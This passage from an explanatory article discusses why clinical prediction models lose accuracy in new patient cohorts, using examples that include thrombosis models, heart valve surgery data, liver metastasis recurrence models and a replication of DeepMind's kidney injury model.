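The patients in cohort 1 were nearly indistinguishable from the original ones, so Debray and colleagues treat this mainly as a test of reproducibility in similar patients. But the predicted risks were clearly too high. The linear predictor averaged −1.72 in one cohort and −1.75 in the other, so the recorded predictors can't explain why fewer patients in cohort 1 had clots. The cause must be something the model doesn't include, perhaps an unrecorded difference between the patients or a difference in how doctors looked for clots.

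Cohorts 2 and 3 were less like the original cohort, but the clot model ranked their patients better because those patients' risks varied more. A high C-statistic for the membership model therefore does not mean that the clot model has failed. If the clot model's C-statistic is also high, the model ranks the new patients well even though they differ from the original cohort.

A membership model may also separate two cohorts by a trivial difference. If one hospital records weight in pounds and the other in kilograms, the C-statistic could be close to 1. This makes the method useful for finding errors, because the team can start by checking the strongest predictor in the membership model.

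The main practical obstacle is that a membership model normally needs individual records from both cohorts. Debray and colleagues ask developers to publish the average and standard deviation of the linear predictor, so that others can at least compare those. Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original data from them. After training on the original patients only, it reconstructs similar patients well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error measures how unusual a patient is. The developers can share the trained network without sharing any patient records.

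An autoencoder can also detect more complicated differences between cohorts than a logistic membership model, which separates them with a straight boundary. In simulations, the logistic model sometimes gave high similarity scores to points far from all the original data.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues used the five largest hospitals in their Dutch heart valve data, with 10,693 patients. They repeatedly built a model on four hospitals and tested it on the fifth. The model performed worse externally than internally for four of the five. When the researchers gave more weight to new patients who resembled the original ones, this gap shrank or disappeared at three of those four hospitals, which suggests that case mix contributed to it, but the gap remained at Hospital 5.

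After weighting, 2.8% of Hospital 5's patients died within 30 days, compared with 3.4% at the other four hospitals. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that patients with the same recorded characteristics had different risks there. But Hospital 5 had only about 45 deaths, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also measured performance with the Brier score, so some of the performance gaps may reflect death rates rather than the quality of the predictions.

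Weighting can also adjust the C-statistic, as De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues propose in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*. Their simulations gave unbiased results only when the weighting model allowed for curved relationships and the two cohorts overlapped enough. If a new cohort includes nobody under 60, no weighting can show how the model would perform in younger patients.

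### Updating as a repair and a test

Updating means adjusting a published model to new patients. The smallest change that restores performance can also suggest why it dropped. The table lists the options, starting with the smallest change.

| Update | Numbers to estimate | What it can repair | Risk of overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | 1 | Predicted risks that are too high or too low overall | Very low |
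| New intercept and slope | 2 | Also risks that are too extreme or too close to the average | Low |
| Re-estimated weights | The intercept and one for each predictor | Also wrong relative weights, and so poor ranking | High in a small cohort |
| Added predictors | At least one more for each new predictor | Also missing information | Highest |

The first two updates leave the ranking of patients unchanged, provided the slope is positive, so they cannot improve the C-statistic.

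In cohort 1 of the thrombosis study by Debray and colleagues, the model needed only a new intercept. Adding −0.52 to the linear predictor reduces a predicted risk of 30% to 20%. In cohort 3, the model needed a new intercept and slope. Debray and colleagues think its predictions may have been too low there because it lacked important predictors. If so, the update would correct the risks on average, but the model would need the missing predictors to distinguish patients who have them from those who don't.

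The same study shows why larger updates need much more data. Cohort 1 included about 127 patients with clots, enough to estimate the intercept with a standard error of 0.11. But the refitted weight for an abnormal D-dimer test was 3.95 with a standard error of 1.01, so its 95% confidence interval ran from about 2.0 to 5.9. The original weight of 2.43 lies inside that interval and had a standard error of only 0.30, so replacing it with the refitted weight would make the estimate much less precise.

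In a more extreme example, almost nobody in Cohort 2 took oral contraceptives, which raise the predicted risk in the original model. Refitting gave them a weight of −7.02, with a standard error of 58.62. Using this weight would reduce the predicted odds of a clot more than a thousandfold for any woman who took them.

An update can also hide a mistake. A new intercept would fully correct the predictions of the replicator who subtracted the wrong average age, and the team might then report that the new hospital has lower-risk patients. If a model needs a new intercept, something shifted the average risk, but the cause could be the patients, the definition of the outcome or the team's own code.

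An updated model needs testing on patients whose data were not used in the update. The recalibrated prediabetes model was not tested this way. Gulati and colleagues' results for cardiovascular models suggest that small updates are often worth trying first.

### When good calibration only reflects similar patients

A model may need no updating in a new cohort only because the new patients resemble those it was developed on. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* that good external calibration depends largely on how similar the two cohorts are, and so doesn't show that a model will work elsewhere. They studied patients at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within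 five years.

The study analysed patients who had surgery alone separately from those who also had chemotherapy. In each group, it trained models at five hospitals and tested each model at the other four. The rank correlation between calibration error and a measure of how much the cohorts differed in predictors and outcomes was 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 with chemotherapy, where 1 means the two measures rank in exactly the same order.

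Researchers who tested the surgery-alone models from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore only in Rotterdam and Yokohama might have concluded that the models worked everywhere. At Johns Hopkins, only 22% of patients were alive without a recurrence after five years. The figures were similar in Rotterdam (25%) and Yokohama (24%), and the models' predictions there were off by less than 10 percentage points on average. In Graz, where the figure was 62%, they were off by nearly 35 points.

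The result is a warning against relying on one or two tests, but part of it is almost inevitable because the similarity measure includes the outcome. A model built where most cancers return will overestimate risk where most do not. For surgery alone, the difference in average five-year outcomes had a correlation of 0.80 with the calibration error, and predicted it better than the full similarity measure did. A new intercept would probably remove much of this error. The 20 comparisons in each group also reuse the same five cohorts, so the small p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

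Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that a hospital unable to recalibrate a model should choose one from a cohort with similar average outcomes. But good calibration alone wouldn't make that model useful. The Graz model was well calibrated for patients treated with surgery alone at the Cleveland Clinic, but it predicted a risk between 20% and 45% for nearly all of them. Using it to decide who should have chemotherapy was hardly better than treating everyone.

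They also tried to make models more robust by weighting each training cohort to resemble the patients in a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results. This improved average calibration at other hospitals for three of the five surgery-alone cohorts and, with the better of two weighting methods, for four of the five chemotherapy cohorts. The C-statistic barely changed.

### Clinical practice inside the data

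Differences in clinical practice are harder to correct for than a difference in average risk, because they can change what individual predictors mean. Even the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which Homer Warner built in 1961, failed on data from elsewhere, according to Lasko and colleagues.

A flexible model can learn to predict from details of how one hospital works, such as which doctor ordered a test, whether it was done at a weekend, or which machine was used for an X-ray. These patterns can improve predictions at that hospital but mislead the model elsewhere. Lasko and colleagues don't think researchers should dismiss them as cheating, since a radiologist also wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why. Removing all of them might make a model more stable, but could also make it much less accurate.

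Their clearest example is a 1997 model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia. Patients with asthma were more likely to survive because doctors were more likely to send them straight to intensive care. The model's predictions could therefore be accurate for patients who received the usual care, but dangerously wrong if used to decide who could safely go home. Someone replicating the model at a hospital that treated asthma patients like everyone else might find that the weight for asthma had changed sign, even though neither team had made a mistake.

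### A kidney injury model and its performance in women

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) investigated several possible causes in one study, *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*. In 2019, Google's AI company DeepMind had published models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The models used the records of 703,782 US veterans, and the best had a C-statistic of 0.921. But 94% of the veterans were men, and because the model was not public, outsiders couldn't check how well it worked for women elsewhere.

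*Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024) describes in detail how a team approximated DeepMind's gradient boosting model, which had scored 0.889. The team chose that model because it could not train a neural network on the secure computers holding the veterans' data. The new version used data from 278,813 veterans and 1,467 predictors, compared with 3,599 in the original. Every six hours, it estimated the risk of each stage of kidney injury. The stages were defined by how far creatinine, a waste product in the blood, had risen.

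For any kidney injury, the new model's C-statistic was 0.820 in veterans. This model was similar to DeepMind's but not the same, and its missing predictors may explain part of the difference from 0.889. For example, it had no billing codes, and a code for kidney cancer had been among DeepMind's most important predictors, possibly because it indicates that surgeons are about to remove a kidney.

Cao and colleagues then applied their model unchanged to the University of Michigan's hospital patients, half of whom were women. The C-statistic rose to 0.847 for any kidney injury but fell from 0.774 to 0.655 for stage 2 or worse. In both cohorts, the model ranked the risk of severe injury (stage 3 or dialysis) less accurately among women than among men.

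One possible reason was that the model had been trained on too few women. Only 94 women in the entire veterans' cohort developed severe injury. To test this explanation, the team continued training the model on 33,077 Michigan hospital stays, adding 10 rounds of trees to the original 160. The table gives the C-statistics for severe injury.

| Test patients | Model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
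| Veterans | Original | 0.711 | 0.839 |
| Michigan | Original | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Michigan | Extended | 0.855 | 0.886 |
| Veterans | Extended | 0.691 | 0.828 |

In Michigan, the extended model performed much better for women, and the gap between the sexes halved. For stage 2 or worse, the C-statistic for all patients rose from 0.655 to 0.818. But the gap did not close in veterans, and Cao and colleagues concluded that a shortage of women in the training data could not fully explain it.

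This test is weaker than it looks because the extension also improved the results for men in Michigan, even though the original training data had included plenty of men. The new trees must therefore have learned something about Michigan patients in general, which might not help female veterans. The update also lowered the C-statistic for injury requiring dialysis in Michigan from 0.956 to 0.935.

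The team next tested whether differences in patient characteristics explained the performance gap for female veterans. It resampled the Michigan women until they matched the female veterans in average age and in the shares who were white, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. The extended model still performed about as well as it had in all Michigan women, so these four characteristics did not explain the gap. Cao and colleagues consider differences in how hospitals care for female veterans a more likely cause, but they inferred this by elimination and did not measure care directly.

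Differences in measurement remain a possible cause. The team identified veterans' other illnesses from the year before admission, but Michigan patients' from the current hospital stay. Heart failure appeared in the records of 23.2% of the Michigan women and 6.5% of the female veterans, and some of that gap may come from the different time periods. If so, matching on heart failure would not have made the two groups truly alike.

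The fall from 0.711 to 0.691 in women after the update could also be due to chance. The veterans' test set contained a fifth of the patients, so it probably included only about 20 women with severe injury. The published 95% confidence interval for the original model in women is 0.652 to 0.770, and the updated model's 0.691 is well within it. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it treats repeated predictions for the same woman as independent. Cao acknowledges that the small number of events could have affected the results.

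Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested a model across six US health systems in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury* and attributed its weaker performance to another cause, risk factors that differed between populations. The performance of newer models still varies a lot between cohorts. One model in *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 review, scored 0.58 in one outside cohort and 0.80 in another. Only two of the 13 studies in the review's results table assessed calibration, so for most of these models readers can't tell whether a new intercept would be enough.
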